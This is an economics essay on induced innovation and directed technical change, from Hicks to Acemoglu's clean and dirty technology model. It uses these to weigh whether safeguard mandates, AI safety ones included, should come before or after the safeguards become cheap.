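# Induced innovation and the timing of regulation: should AI safety mandates come before or after safety techniques are cheap?

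## Induced innovation from Hicks to directed technical change

Induced innovation is invention whose amount or direction responds to prices, demand or regulation. The idea entered economics in 1932, when John Hicks remarked in *The Theory of Wages* that expensive labour encourages labour-saving inventions. Economists have since applied it to rice breeding, the pay of university graduates and climate policy. Its current form, directed technical change, consists of growth models in which profit-seeking researchers choose which kind of technology to improve.

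For regulators, induced innovation raises a question of timing. Suppose a safeguard exists but is expensive. It might be a chimney filter or an AI safety technique, meaning a method that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe but requires money or computing power, or makes the system less useful. The regulator can now impose a mandate, a legal duty to use the safeguard by a stated date, and firms will pay the high price. Or the regulator can wait until the safeguard is cheap. Waiting is sensible if the price will fall anyway. But few people have a reason to improve a safeguard that nobody has to buy, so the mandate itself may make it cheap.

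To decide when to mandate a safeguard, a regulator needs to know why its price would fall, as well as what it costs today. Suppose a safeguard would cost each of ten firms 10 million dollars a year and prevent harm worth 6 million a year at each firm. A mandate at that price loses 40 million a year. If the mandate prompts research that lowers the price to 4 million after two years, it loses 80 million in the first two years, gains 20 million in each later year, and breaks even at the end of the sixth, ignoring interest and the cost of the research. If the price would have fallen to 4 million in two years without the mandate, a regulator who waited would have had the same later gains and avoided the 80 million loss.

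### Harm to others and knowledge spillovers

An unregulated market tends to produce too little of such a safeguard, for two reasons. First, a firm that pollutes or sells a dangerous product does not bear all the damage, so it spends too little on abatement, which means reducing the harm. Second, a firm that does research does not collect all the benefit, because rivals study the invention, hire the engineers and build on the result. Economists call this benefit to others a knowledge spillover. Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, describe the version common in growth models, in which an inventor improves the current technology and also gives every later inventor a better starting point.

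Knowledge spillovers discourage research on dishwashers as much as research on chimney filters. Demand for filters is also too low because polluters are not charged for the harm they cause. When a safeguard faces both problems, they compound each other, since inventors capture only part of the value of meeting a demand that is already too low.

The usual remedies match the two failures. A tax charges firms for each unit of harm and lets them find the cheapest way to reduce it, while a mandate prescribes a standard or safeguard. Both create demand for abatement, but neither pays inventors for what competitors learn from their work. A research subsidy pays inventors but doesn't require anyone to use their inventions. In the 2012 model of clean and dirty technology that Hémous and Olsen review, the best policy therefore combines a carbon tax with research subsidies.

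This weakens the argument that mandating a safeguard before it is worth its price is justified because the mandate will stimulate research. A subsidy may fund the same research without making every firm install an expensive early version. The case for a mandate is stronger where researchers need real customers, or where the harm done before the safeguard gets cheaper is large enough to justify the high price by itself.

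### Hicks's claim and Salter's objection

Hicks wanted to explain why so many inventions save labour. He argued that when the relative prices of factors (inputs such as labour, land or capital) change, inventors look for ways to use less of whichever one "has become relatively expensive". Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, considers this the earliest discussion of the question. The Spectator (1933) praised the "new and illuminating classification" in Hicks's book, which separated autonomous inventions, which would occur regardless of price changes, from induced inventions, which result from them.

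The book also gave economists the elasticity of substitution, on which the modern theory depends. This elasticity, written ε, measures how readily users switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If one input becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to the other and users cut their relative use of it by 2 per cent, ε is 2. Two inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Flatau (2020), in *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*, counts the concept among the book's significant contributions and thinks Hicks was too hard on himself when he later disowned the work.

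The hypothesis had a doubtful reputation for about thirty years, largely because of an objection economists associate with W. E. G. Salter. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986) explain it in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*, a survey of research on technical change. A competitive firm hires workers until the last pound spent on wages brings in as much as the last pound spent on machines. If wages rise, the firm uses fewer workers and more machines until the two returns are equal again. At that point no input is "relatively expensive" in the sense Hicks needs. The firm wants to cut its costs, but saving a pound on wages is worth exactly as much to it as saving a pound on machinery, so high wages give it no reason to look for labour-saving inventions in particular.

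The same reasoning applies to regulation. A firm that has to buy a costly safeguard wants to lower its total costs, but it could look for savings in packaging or rent just as well as in the safeguard.

Part of the disagreement was about words. Salter counted any design that engineers could develop from existing scientific knowledge as already available, so he regarded developing a new design as a choice among known techniques. Thirtle and Ruttan therefore call his rejection of induced innovation semantic. Hicks later admitted that he had left it unclear whether an induced invention was new technology or a switch within existing technology. But settling the definitions does not answer the substantive point that all savings are worth the same. To answer it, one has to argue that some savings are easier to find than others, or larger once found.

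### Kennedy's frontier and its missing researchers

Charles Kennedy offered a reply of that kind in 1964, and Paul Samuelson developed it the following year. Kennedy supposed that firms choose among possible improvements along an innovation possibility frontier. A firm can improve labour productivity faster only by improving capital productivity more slowly, and each further increase in one rate requires a larger reduction in the other.

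Write g_L and g_K for the yearly percentage improvements in the productivity of labour and capital, and s for capital's share of total cost. The firm's unit cost then falls each year by

(1 − s) × g_L + s × g_K

and the firm picks the point on the frontier where this sum is largest. Take s = 0.3. A 1 per cent improvement in labour productivity cuts unit cost by 0.7 per cent, and the same improvement in capital productivity cuts it by 0.3 per cent. The firm should therefore give up a point of labour improvement only if it gets more than 2.33 points of capital improvement in exchange. Salter was right that a pound is a pound, but a given percentage improvement saves more pounds when it applies to a bigger bill.

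Invention here depends on an input's share of cost, which need not rise with its price. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of capital and the elasticity of substitution, ε, is 0.5, firms cut their relative use of labour by only about 5 per cent, so labour takes a larger share of cost and attracts more improvement. If ε is 2, they cut it by about 20 per cent, so labour's share shrinks and it attracts less improvement. Hicks's claim therefore holds only for inputs that are hard to replace.

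Samuelson, and separately Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps, put the frontier into the standard growth model. With ε below 1, labour's share of income stabilises, because when it rises, firms turn to labour-saving improvements that bring it back down. This made the theory attractive in the 1960s, when economists were puzzled that the division of income between labour and capital seemed so stable.

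Critics found several problems with Kennedy's frontier. In his model nobody does research or pays for it. Improvements arrive each year, and the firm chooses their mixture. William Nordhaus complained, as Thirtle and Ruttan report, that competition could last in such a model only if "a new book of blueprints falls from the sky every period". Jon Elster objected that Kennedy "invokes maximisation without a maximiser", since he did not explain how a firm finds the frontier or moves along it. The frontier also stayed the same however much labour-saving a firm had already achieved, and Hans Binswanger thought that no real research process could behave like that.

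This was hard to repair with the theory of the time. Acemoglu traces the difficulty to increasing returns. Doubling the workers and machines in the model doubles output, and doubling their productivity as well quadruples it. Under perfect competition, wages and the rent on capital use up the firm's whole revenue, leaving nothing to pay for the research that raised productivity. Kennedy and his successors avoided the problem by assuming that firms maximise the current rate of cost reduction rather than profit over time, a rule that Acemoglu finds hard to justify.

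A model in which research is free cannot show what it costs to redirect research this year or whether it would cost more in ten years, which is a serious gap for a question about timing.

### Rice, fertiliser and farm machinery

A second line of work stayed closer to Hicks. In 1966 Syed Ahmad proposed that input prices guide a firm's choice among the techniques it could develop with a fixed amount of time and inventive skill. Binswanger then added the cost of research. In his model, a firm spends more on research that saves a particular input when the expected present value of that input's total cost rises, and less when the research becomes more expensive or less productive.

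This version answers Salter better than Kennedy's does, because the firm now compares what each line of research would save with what it would cost. It also applies most directly to mandates. Present value means future costs discounted to today, so a duty that begins in five years can induce research now if firms expect it to be enforced. If they put the chance of enforcement at one half, the expected cost is half as large and the inducement is smaller too.

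Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan supplied the early empirical case by comparing Japanese and American agriculture from 1880 to 1960. They started from the identity that output per worker equals land per worker multiplied by output per unit of land. Machinery raises the first term, since one person with a reaper can work more ground. Better seed and fertiliser raise the second. A country short of farm labour, such as the United States, should therefore invent machines, and a country short of land, such as Japan, should improve its crops. In *Induced Technical and Institutional Change Evaluation and Reassessment*, a later account of their work, Hayami and Ruttan (1993) recall that Hayami had been impressed by how Japanese breeders, as fertiliser became cheaper relative to land over a long period, produced rice varieties that could use more of it.

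The statistical test asked whether the amount of fertiliser per hectare moved with prices as the hypothesis predicted. It should rise when fertiliser becomes cheaper relative to land, and also when labour becomes dearer relative to land, because farmers then replace weeding and other handwork with chemicals. Thirtle and Ruttan report that the results strongly supported the hypothesis, and that other researchers extended the analysis to Britain, France, Denmark and Germany. (Ruttan was of course reviewing his own work here.)

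But farmers might spread more fertiliser when it is cheap even if nobody had invented anything. Binswanger made this criticism in a term paper as a graduate student, after hearing Ruttan present the results in 1970. He then devised a method that divides a change in cost shares into a part due to substitution with existing techniques and a part due to new technology. Hayami and Ruttan later conceded that their own method had been "more of a plausibility test". Researchers have since looked more closely by using patent records to count inventions directly.

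They also acknowledged that it was odd to use a theory of the profit-seeking firm to explain the conduct of government employees, since public experiment stations and universities had done much of the research, above all on crops. One of their anecdotes suggests how prices might influence these researchers. In 1964, at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, the Japanese plant physiologist Akira Tanaka and an American agronomist, James Moomaw, reported sharply different results from the same fertiliser experiment. Tanaka had used a great deal of labour to control the weeds. Moomaw had waited until the weeds were competing with the rice and then applied herbicide, which also killed some of the rice. Each had followed the practice of his home country, and labour was cheap in Japan and expensive in the United States. If prices influence research partly through habits like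 these, research may be slow to change direction when prices change.

Prices also cannot produce discoveries for which the science is missing. HINDSIGHT, a study for the US Department of Defense, looked at twenty major weapons systems and concluded that military need had motivated most of the important research behind them. Studies for the National Science Foundation looked back much further than HINDSIGHT's twenty years and found that basic science played a far larger role. The economist F. M. Scherer tested demand and scientific opportunity together. According to Thirtle and Ruttan's summary, he found that inventions followed demand closely in capital goods and less closely in industrial materials, and that a measure of the richness of an industry's knowledge base helped explain the differences. This implies that a mandate with a deadline a few years away will mostly draw on existing science.

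### Acemoglu's model of profit-seeking researchers

Growth theorists solved the problem of paying for research around 1990. In the models of Paul Romer and others, an inventor holds a monopoly on a new machine, and the profit from selling it above cost pays for the research. The firms that buy the machine compete and take its quality as given. Because the inventors and users of technology are separate in these models, increasing returns no longer prevent a sensible solution.

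Daron Acemoglu used this device in 1998 to rebuild the theory of induced innovation, and generalized it in *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002). He started from a puzzle about American wages. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of skilled workers grew relative to unskilled workers, which would ordinarily lower their relative pay, but their relative pay rose. Acemoglu suggested that the larger supply had itself attracted inventions that made skilled workers more productive.

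In the model, skilled workers make one good with their own kind of machine, unskilled workers make a second good with another kind, and other firms combine the two goods into a final product. Each scientist decides which kind of machine to work on. A successful scientist improves one machine by a fixed proportion and earns monopoly profits on it until somebody else improves it further. Profit is larger when the good that the machine helps to make sells at a higher price, and larger when more workers use the machine. These are the two forces at the centre of the theory:

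- The price effect is the pull of research towards the input that is scarce and therefore expensive.
- The market size effect is the pull of research towards the input with more users to sell to.

The price effect is a modern version of Hicks's idea. The market size effect was new, and Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, presents it as the force missing from the literature of the 1960s. The two effects oppose each other because an abundant input has many users but a low price.

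The elasticity of substitution settles which is stronger. Suppose there are four million workers of a common type and one million of a scarce type, and that the two kinds of machine are equally advanced and equally easy to improve. The formula that Hémous and Olsen derive then makes the profit from research for the common type, divided by the profit from research for the scarce type, equal to 4 raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two types of worker. (It is above 1 whenever ε, the elasticity between the two goods they make, is above 1, and below 1 whenever ε is below 1.)

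| Elasticity σ | Market size effect | Price effect | Profit from research for the common type, relative to the scarce type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |

In every row, the market for technology that common workers use is four times as large as the market for technology that scarce workers use. With an elasticity of 0.5, the scarce workers limit output, so the good they make becomes very expensive and research for them is four times as profitable as research for common workers. With an elasticity of 2, buyers can switch to the good that common workers make, so the price of the scarce good rises much less and research for the larger market is more profitable.

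A safeguard can be a substitute or a complement. Solar and coal power are roughly substitutes, so research between them tends to follow the larger market. But when the law requires a safeguard in every unit sold, a firm cannot respond to its high price by using less of it per unit. In the model, the mandate makes the safeguard and the product strong complements. It also makes every producer a customer for the safeguard, so price and market size both draw research towards it. This effect is much weaker if the mandate covers few firms or if firms can escape it by changing the product.

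In the general model, a lead in one technology can make further research on it more or less profitable, depending on σ and on how freely knowledge passes between the two fields. When the inputs are good substitutes and little knowledge crosses over, the leading technology earns most of the revenue and attracts the research, which extends its lead. When spillovers are strong, the lagging technology benefits from discoveries in the leading one, and both can keep improving.

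The wage puzzle shows how far an estimate can go wrong if it holds technology fixed. Suppose σ = 2 and spillovers between the two fields are fairly strong (δ = 0.25 in Hémous and Olsen, where 1 means no spillovers). If the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers doubles and machines stay the same, the relative wage of skilled workers falls by 29 per cent. Once research has adjusted, that wage is 41 per cent above its starting level. This reversal happens only if σ exceeds 2 − δ. With σ = 1.5 and the same δ, the relative wage ends up about 24 per cent below its starting level. An estimate of the cost of a mandate that assumes today's techniques can go wrong in the same way, and the size of the error depends on magnitudes that have to be measured case by case.

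### Research and learning by doing

All of this concerns research, meaning deliberate efforts to improve a technique, often before anybody uses it. Costs also fall through learning by doing, as firms get better at a technique by using it. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz were thinking mainly of learning by doing in 1969 when they argued that progress is local, improving the technique in use and similar ones but leaving others unchanged. They asked whether a firm would want to raise productivity "on handcarts as well as forklift trucks".

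Learning by doing and deliberate research can push technical progress in different directions. Under learning by doing, techniques improve because people use them and the price effect plays no role, so a scarce input always attracts less improvement, whatever the elasticity. Acemoglu doubts that learning by doing is the main source of progress, since companies and governments spend heavily on research and patent the results, but he accepts that it is important for some technologies.

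This difference affects when a mandate should take effect. If a safeguard gets cheaper only through use, its price won't fall until some firm uses it. When no firm volunteers, it is hard to find a substitute for an early requirement, perhaps one limited to a few firms. If the safeguard gets cheaper through research, an announced future deadline or a subsidy may be enough to lower the price, and firms need not install the expensive version in the meantime.

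In practice the distinction is blurred. Richard Nelson, whom Thirtle and Ruttan quote, pictured a firm as having some techniques it can use with confidence, others that would take some research and practice, and others it is quite unsure about, which would need far more of both. A mandate for a familiar technique mostly leads firms to practice using it. A technology-forcing mandate, one that existing techniques cannot meet or can meet only at high cost when it is enacted, requires research first, and neither the regulator nor the firm knows beforehand how much.

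## Clean and dirty technology: a model in which delay makes switching costlier

Climate economics supplies the best-known argument for acting before a cleaner technique is cheap. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy in which a clean technology competes with a more advanced dirty one. It concludes that waiting is costly even apart from the extra pollution, because researchers keep improving the dirty technology and the clean one falls further behind. The model includes carbon taxes and research subsidies but no mandates, so applying its conclusion to a legal duty requires further argument.

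### Two inputs and a fixed number of scientists

Firms in the model make a final product from a clean input and a dirty input, such as non-fossil and fossil energy. Workers and machines produce each input. Workers can move between the two sectors, but each machine works in only one.

At the start of each period, scientists choose which sector's machines to improve, as in Acemoglu's earlier model. Here a patent lasts only one period. The number of scientists is also fixed, so more clean research means less dirty research.

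Producing the dirty input lowers the quality of the environment, which recovers gradually as long as it is above zero. If quality reaches zero, it stays there. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an environmental disaster.

Write A_c and A_d for the average quality of clean and dirty machines. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, the expected profit from clean research divided by the expected profit from dirty research is

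(p_c / p_d)^(1/(1 − α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

where p is the price of an input, L is the number of workers who produce it, and α is the share of income spent on machines. The price term is the price effect and the worker term is the market size effect. The last term is the direct productivity effect. Because a success improves a machine by a fixed proportion, it adds more to a good machine than to a poor one.

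The three terms depend on one another. Better machines make an input cheaper, and if users can easily switch to it, the lower price attracts customers and therefore workers. Suppose dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones and α is one third, the value in the paper's simulations. If we ignore the small improvement during the current period, the equations give these figures.

| Elasticity of substitution ε | Price effect | Market size effect | Direct productivity effect | Profit from clean research relative to dirty |
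|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.26 | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The clean input's higher price doubles the reward for improving it, while its poorer machines halve the reward. These effects cancel however large the gap in machine quality, so the relative reward for research depends only on market size. At ε = 3, the clean sector employs 40 per cent as many workers as the dirty sector, and clean research earns 40 per cent as much. At ε = 0.5, users cannot do without the clean input, so the clean sector needs more workers than the dirty sector and its scientists earn more.

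### Why research stays in the dirty sector

With ε = 3 and no policy, every scientist in this example works on dirty machines. In the simulations, research improves a sector's machines by 2 per cent a year when all scientists work there, so after ten years the gap has grown from 2 to 2.44, and clean research is about 30 per cent as profitable as dirty research. Scientists then have even less reason to switch than at the start. This is path dependence, the tendency of research to continue where past research has made progress. Dirty output grows without limit, which leads to disaster.

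A research subsidy can reverse the process. The government has to raise the profit from clean research to about two and a half times its unsubsidised level, at which point all the scientists switch. Clean machines then improve by 2 per cent a year and catch up with the dirty ones after 35 years. From then on, clean research is profitable without the subsidy, so the government can end it.

If the government starts ten years later, it needs a larger subsidy, and closing the gap takes 45 years instead of 35, so the subsidy ends 55 years from now. Each year of waiting thus postpones the end of the policy by two years, because the subsidy starts a year later and the wider gap takes an extra year to close.

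Redirecting research doesn't by itself guarantee that dirty production falls. Better clean technology makes the final product cheaper, and since machines are made from that product, the dirty sector buys more of them. In the long run dirty output grows at roughly 1 − ε(1 − α) times the rate at which clean technology improves. It therefore stays level or shrinks if ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is one third. Acemoglu and colleagues call clean and dirty inputs strong substitutes in this case. At ε = 3 dirty output eventually shrinks by about 2 per cent a year, so a temporary subsidy prevents a disaster if the environment was in good enough condition at the start.

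Weak substitutes have an ε above 1 but below that threshold. At ε = 1.25, dirty output keeps growing by about a third of 1 per cent a year even after people stop improving dirty machines. Because this growth never ends, preventing a disaster requires permanent regulation.

If clean and dirty inputs are complements, a temporary subsidy to clean research does not help. Scientists already prefer the less advanced clean sector, and once it catches up, they split between the two sectors. The subsidy does not change that long-run split. Because the economy needs both inputs, dirty output grows with the rest of the economy, and only stopping growth can prevent disaster.

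The dirty technology can also lose its advantage without any policy. If it depends on an exhaustible resource such as oil, and extraction gets more expensive as the stock shrinks, customers move to substitutes and research eventually follows. Acemoglu and colleagues still find that an unregulated economy leaves the environmental harm and the knowledge spillovers uncorrected. They also show that this shift may fail to happen if the resource is privately owned and its price rises too slowly.

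### Slower growth after a late start

Switching research to clean technology slows growth at first because scientists stop improving the machines that produce most of the economy's output. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this cost by T, the number of periods the economy needs after the switch to reach the output it would have reached in one period without the switch.

For substitutes, their expression for total output simplifies to

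Y = (A_c^m + A_d^m)^(1/m), with m = (1 − α)(ε − 1)

Write g for the yearly improvement that research produces and R for the technology gap A_d/A_c. A year of dirty research multiplies A_d by 1 + g, while T years of clean research multiply A_c by (1 + g)^T. The two routes lead to the same output when

(1 + g)^(mT) + R^m = 1 + R^m × (1 + g)^m

Solving for T gives

T = ln(1 + R^m × ((1 + g)^m − 1)) / (m × ln(1 + g))

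The published formula rounds this up to a whole number of periods, but the table shows the unrounded value when α is one third, g is 2 per cent and dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones today.

| ε | Years to achieve one year's growth if research switches now | The same if research switches in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 27.9 |

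T rises steeply with ε because firms that can easily replace an inferior input hardly use it. Improving the clean machines by 2 per cent raises total output in the first year by 0.57 per cent at ε = 3, but by only 0.03 per cent at ε = 10. Easy substitution therefore makes a temporary policy sufficient but delay more expensive.

How realistic a gap of 2 is depends on the elasticity. At ε = 10, it would mean that firms used only about one unit of clean energy for every hundred units of dirty energy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne, 2011), a critical comment with the same title as the original paper, puts the ratio of clean to dirty energy in the calibration at about 0.16. With that ratio, the model's equations imply a gap of 2.5 at ε = 3 but only 1.3 at ε = 10. Ten years of delay then lengthen T from 3.3 to 4.2 years at ε = 3, and from 4.2 to 9.7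 years at ε = 10. Delay still lengthens T more when substitution is easy, but the extreme figures in the last row of the table disappear.

### Simulated losses from delay

T measures only the growth lost at the start of the switch, and leaves out pollution and any preference for consuming now rather than later. To include both, Acemoglu and colleagues fitted the model to world energy supply from 2002 to 2006 and defined disaster as 6°C of warming. They used elasticities of 3 and 10, and annual discount rates of 0.1 per cent, from Nicholas Stern's work on climate change, and 1.5 per cent, from William Nordhaus's. They then compared the best policy starting immediately with the best policy starting later. They expressed the loss from delay as the percentage cut in consumption in every period that would reduce welfare by the same amount.

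| Delay | ε = 10, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 10, discount rate 1.5% | ε = 3, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| 20 years | 13.37 | 0.73 | 3.88 | 0.10 |
| 30 years | 16.49 | 0.79 | 5.52 | 0.20 |

A ten-year delay can cost 8.5 per cent of consumption or almost nothing, depending at least as much on the discount rate as on the elasticity of substitution (ε). Delay is very costly when substitution is easy and the discount rate is low. With ε = 3 and the higher discount rate, a government could wait thirty years and lose 0.2 per cent of consumption.

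That last result is less surprising given that, in this case, even the best policy leaves research in the dirty sector for about 50 years. The main effect of a short delay is therefore to lose the early carbon tax. The carbon tax rises for more than 185 years, and the temperature rises for about 300 years to a level fairly close to the disaster threshold. In the other cases, research switches at once. At ε = 10, the clean input supplies 90 per cent of production within 30 years, and the temperature returns to its pre-industrial level after about 90. At ε = 3 with the lower discount rate, production takes more than a century to switch.

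Without a research subsidy, a carbon tax has to both reduce pollution today and make the clean market large enough to attract scientists. In the simulations with ε = 10 and the higher discount rate of 1.5 per cent, such a tax has to start 40 times higher than it would alongside a subsidy. Relying on the tax alone costs 1.02 per cent of consumption for ε = 10 and 1.92 per cent for ε = 3 at the lower discount rate, and 1.66 and 3.15 per cent at the higher rate.

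Acemoglu and colleagues remark that the losses from using a tax without a research subsidy are typically smaller than those from delay. This holds at the lower discount rate, but at the higher rate the loss from using a tax alone exceeds the loss from a thirty-year delay for both elasticities. At ε = 3, the loss is 3.15 per cent with the tax alone and 0.20 per cent with the delay. On these assumptions, a government that needed thirty years to set up research subsidies would lose less by waiting for them than by acting now with a tax alone.

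### The dispute over substitution

Hourcade and colleagues programmed the same model and objected to the optimistic reading of it. At ε = 10, a carbon tax starting at only 10 dollars per tonne was enough, but growth fell from 2 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent in the first decade and remained slow for forty years. The output formula above gives about the same growth for that decade, 0.52 per cent, when the gap is 1.3. Acemoglu and colleagues had written that environmental goals were achievable "without sacrificing (much or any) long-run growth". This is accurate about the long run, since growth recovers, but people living through the forty years of slow growth would sacrifice a lot.

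At ε = 3 the tax becomes heavy. With the lower discount rate, Hourcade and colleagues found that it started at 45 dollars per tonne and stayed in place for more than 150 years. With the higher rate, it reached 400 dollars after 50 years and raised revenue worth 23 per cent of output, but still did not avert catastrophic climate change in their runs.

They also considered both elasticities, ε = 3 and ε = 10, far too high. They calculated that a 1 per cent price rise would reduce demand for the dirty input by 1.5 per cent at ε = 3 and by 2.4 per cent at ε = 10, whereas surveys of petrol demand find reductions of only 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. They inferred that ε is "certainly below 1". With ε = 0.5, controlling the climate in the model required an end to long-run growth, and the tax started at 350 dollars per tonne.

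That inference is too strong. A driver with a petrol car can't fill it with wind power, so petrol demand reveals little about what firms and households could do after replacing their equipment. Hourcade and colleagues note that much of the capital in the energy system lasts more than fifty years and that energy sources may one day be fairly easy to substitute. They also concede a problem with their own value. If the elasticity ε were below 1, scientists in the model would have preferred clean research without any subsidy, yet most research went into dirty technology. Either the elasticity is above 1 or the model misses something important about how researchers choose what to work on. In *Modelling the redirection of technical change* (2014), a later version of the criticism, Pottier, Hourcade and Espagne put more of the blame on the model, which they considered too aggregated to guide policy.

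More direct estimates of ε are higher. Jo (2021), in *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy with Directed Technical Change*, examined the energy use of 12,864 French manufacturing firms between 1995 and 2015. A firm's choices can affect the energy price it pays, so Jo used national energy prices to isolate the effect of price on firms' choices. Jo estimated a long-run elasticity between 2 and 5, and also cites a range of 1.7 to 2.9 from data on whole sectors and an estimate of about 3 from a model of the energy transition.

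All of these estimates exceed 1.5, the threshold for strong substitutes, but none is close to 10. They support using the ε = 3 columns of the simulation, where a ten-year delay causes a loss of 2.30 or 0.04 per cent, rather than the 8.50 per cent figure that makes the most striking case for acting quickly. But Jo counts all electricity and steam as clean, so the estimates describe how readily a factory replaces fuel with electricity, which may differ from how readily a country replaces coal plants with wind farms.

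Jo's results on technology also fit the model fairly well. Over the period as a whole, technical progress favoured dirty energy. Clean energy cost 3.5 times as much as dirty energy in 1995 and still cost somewhat more in 2015. Progress began to favour clean energy in later years, at about the time French public spending on clean energy research overtook spending on fossil fuel research. The price gap was also narrowing, so it is hard to know how much the public spending contributed to the shift.

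### Knowledge and scientists that move

The widening gap depends on the basic model's assumption that a discovery about dirty machines does nothing to improve clean ones. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption for fossil fuels and renewable energy, where they see little direct transfer of knowledge. They add that some knowledge could flow between the sectors without changing their qualitative results, as long as a sufficiently advanced clean sector could keep growing mainly through its own research.

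But delay widens the gap less if clean technology also improves in the meantime. Suppose clean technology improves by 1 per cent a year without any research of its own, while scientists improve dirty technology by 2 per cent. After ten years, an initial gap of 2 has grown to 2.21 instead of 2.44. At ε = 10, if nothing else in the calculation changes, T is 23.1 years rather than 27.9, so delay adds about four and a half years instead of nine. If every improvement in dirty technology improved clean technology equally, delay would not widen the gap. The effect of delaying a mandate for a particular safeguard therefore depends partly on whether progress in the main product also improves that safeguard.

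Scientists in the basic model move instantly and are as productive in the new sector as in the old one. *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?* (Nowzohour, 2021) dropped this assumption. A scientist new to the clean sector was less likely to succeed there in her first period, and the penalty increased with the number of others who moved at the same time. Examples would be a combustion engineer learning battery chemistry, or new firms all looking for funding at once.

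In Nowzohour's simulations, the best policy then took about 15 years to move scientists into clean technology, instead of 5. It also required a higher carbon tax and a higher research subsidy at the beginning. A slow response to a strong policy therefore doesn't prove that the policy has failed.

Nowzohour also considers a government that overlooks the cost of moving. It sets a subsidy that would be just large enough if moving were free, so nobody moves. Dirty research continues, the gap widens, and the economy reaches disaster even though it paid for the policy. Nowzohour concludes that a regulator unsure of these costs should make the policy too strict rather than too lax.

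This all-or-nothing result arises largely because either sector in the model can absorb every scientist without the extra ones becoming less productive, so a small difference in profit can move all of them. Nowzohour describes work by Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl in which crowding makes additional research less productive, so scientists spread across both sectors. In such a model, a policy that was slightly too weak would presumably still attract clean research, but somewhat less of it.

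Hourcade and colleagues raised a different objection, that the model fixes the supply of scientists when in reality a government can also increase the total amount of research. When they let people move between production and research, the model implausibly required 37 per cent of the population to work in research for the economy to grow at 2 per cent a year. The objection casts doubt on the exact size of the simulated losses. It also suggests that a regulator could reduce the cost of switching by training new researchers, since fewer would then have to leave the old field.

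*Transition to Clean Technology* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit, Douglas Hanley and William Kerr, estimates a similar model using data on firms in the American energy sector. Its best policy also combines research subsidies with carbon taxes, and the transition is slow when the dirty technology starts well ahead. Because the estimates use firm data, this agreement adds some support to the earlier paper's findings, but it is not independent confirmation, since the two papers share an author and a central mechanism.

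### Replacing the tax and subsidy with a mandate

In this model, a mandate can attract scientists only by changing what firms buy. The equations imply that expected profit from research in a sector is proportional to sales of that sector's input. A law requiring a minimum share of clean input would therefore shift research from dirty to clean technology once clean sales equal dirty sales.

Given the gaps calculated from the energy data, a mandate would have to raise clean energy's share from about 14 per cent without regulation to about 35 per cent at ε = 3, or about 45 per cent at ε = 10, before scientists moved to the clean sector. A mandate of 20 per cent would make firms use more of the inferior clean input and leave every scientist in the dirty sector. The required share would also have to rise to one half as the clean technology caught up, because producers would have to sell more units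 of a cheaper clean input to earn the same revenue.

In this respect a mandate resembles a carbon tax without a research subsidy. Relying on the tax alone loses between 1.02 and 3.15 per cent of consumption, and this range is therefore a better guide to the cost of an early mandate than the results for the full policy. A government that combines a modest mandate with a research subsidy can avoid much of that cost.

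Patents in the model last for one period, which is five years in the simulations, so scientists care only about sales in the current period. A law passed today that takes effect in ten years would therefore not change what scientists work on until it was in force. This result comes from the short patents, which are a simplification. Nowzohour reports that Greaker and Heggedal gave inventors longer patents and found that future carbon taxes then encourage clean research today, which makes the subsidy less important. A future mandate should work in the same way if firms believe in it. The model's case against delay therefore applies to delay in creating an incentive for research, and announcing a mandate early with a later deadline may already create that incentive.

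Announcing a mandate in advance helps less when a safeguard improves only through use. Nowzohour cites a version of the model, by Mattauch, Creutzig and Edenhofer, in which learning by doing replaces research and the best policy is permanent.

Finally, many safeguards are additions to the dirty technology, like a filter on a coal plant's chimney, rather than replacements for it, like a wind farm. Acemoglu and colleagues briefly examine a variant of their model in which scientists either make machines more productive or make existing machines less polluting. Subsidies for cleaner machines can still prevent disaster in this variant, but they have to be permanent, and they reduce long-run growth because they draw scientists away from improving productivity.

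A mandate for such an add-on would have to be permanent too, because a plant saves money by leaving the filter off, however cheap it becomes. The argument against delay is also weaker, because it depends on two technologies competing for the same customers. Better coal plants take customers from wind farms and so discourage research on wind power, but they don't take customers from filters. While no law requires filters, research on them may stand still, and the harm continues. But a regulator who starts ten years late does not necessarily face a harder research problem, unless the plants have changed so much that existing filters no longer fit them.

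## Energy prices and patents: tests of whether research follows prices

The argument that delay makes switching costlier assumes that researchers work on whatever pays best. Economists have tested this assumption mainly on energy, whose price jumped after 1973, fell in the 1980s and has always varied between countries. Binswanger's objection to the farm studies applies here too, because people may respond to expensive energy by buying efficient products that already exist. So economists need to observe inventions, or at least what manufacturers can make, separately from what customers choose.

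### Air conditioners and water heaters

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The induced innovation hypothesis and energy-saving technological change*, did this by studying the products themselves. Their data came from Sears catalogues published between 1958 and 1993, according to *Fueling the innovative process*, a later study of oil prices and car patents. They used the models on sale at each date to estimate which combinations of purchase cost and energy efficiency manufacturers could achieve.

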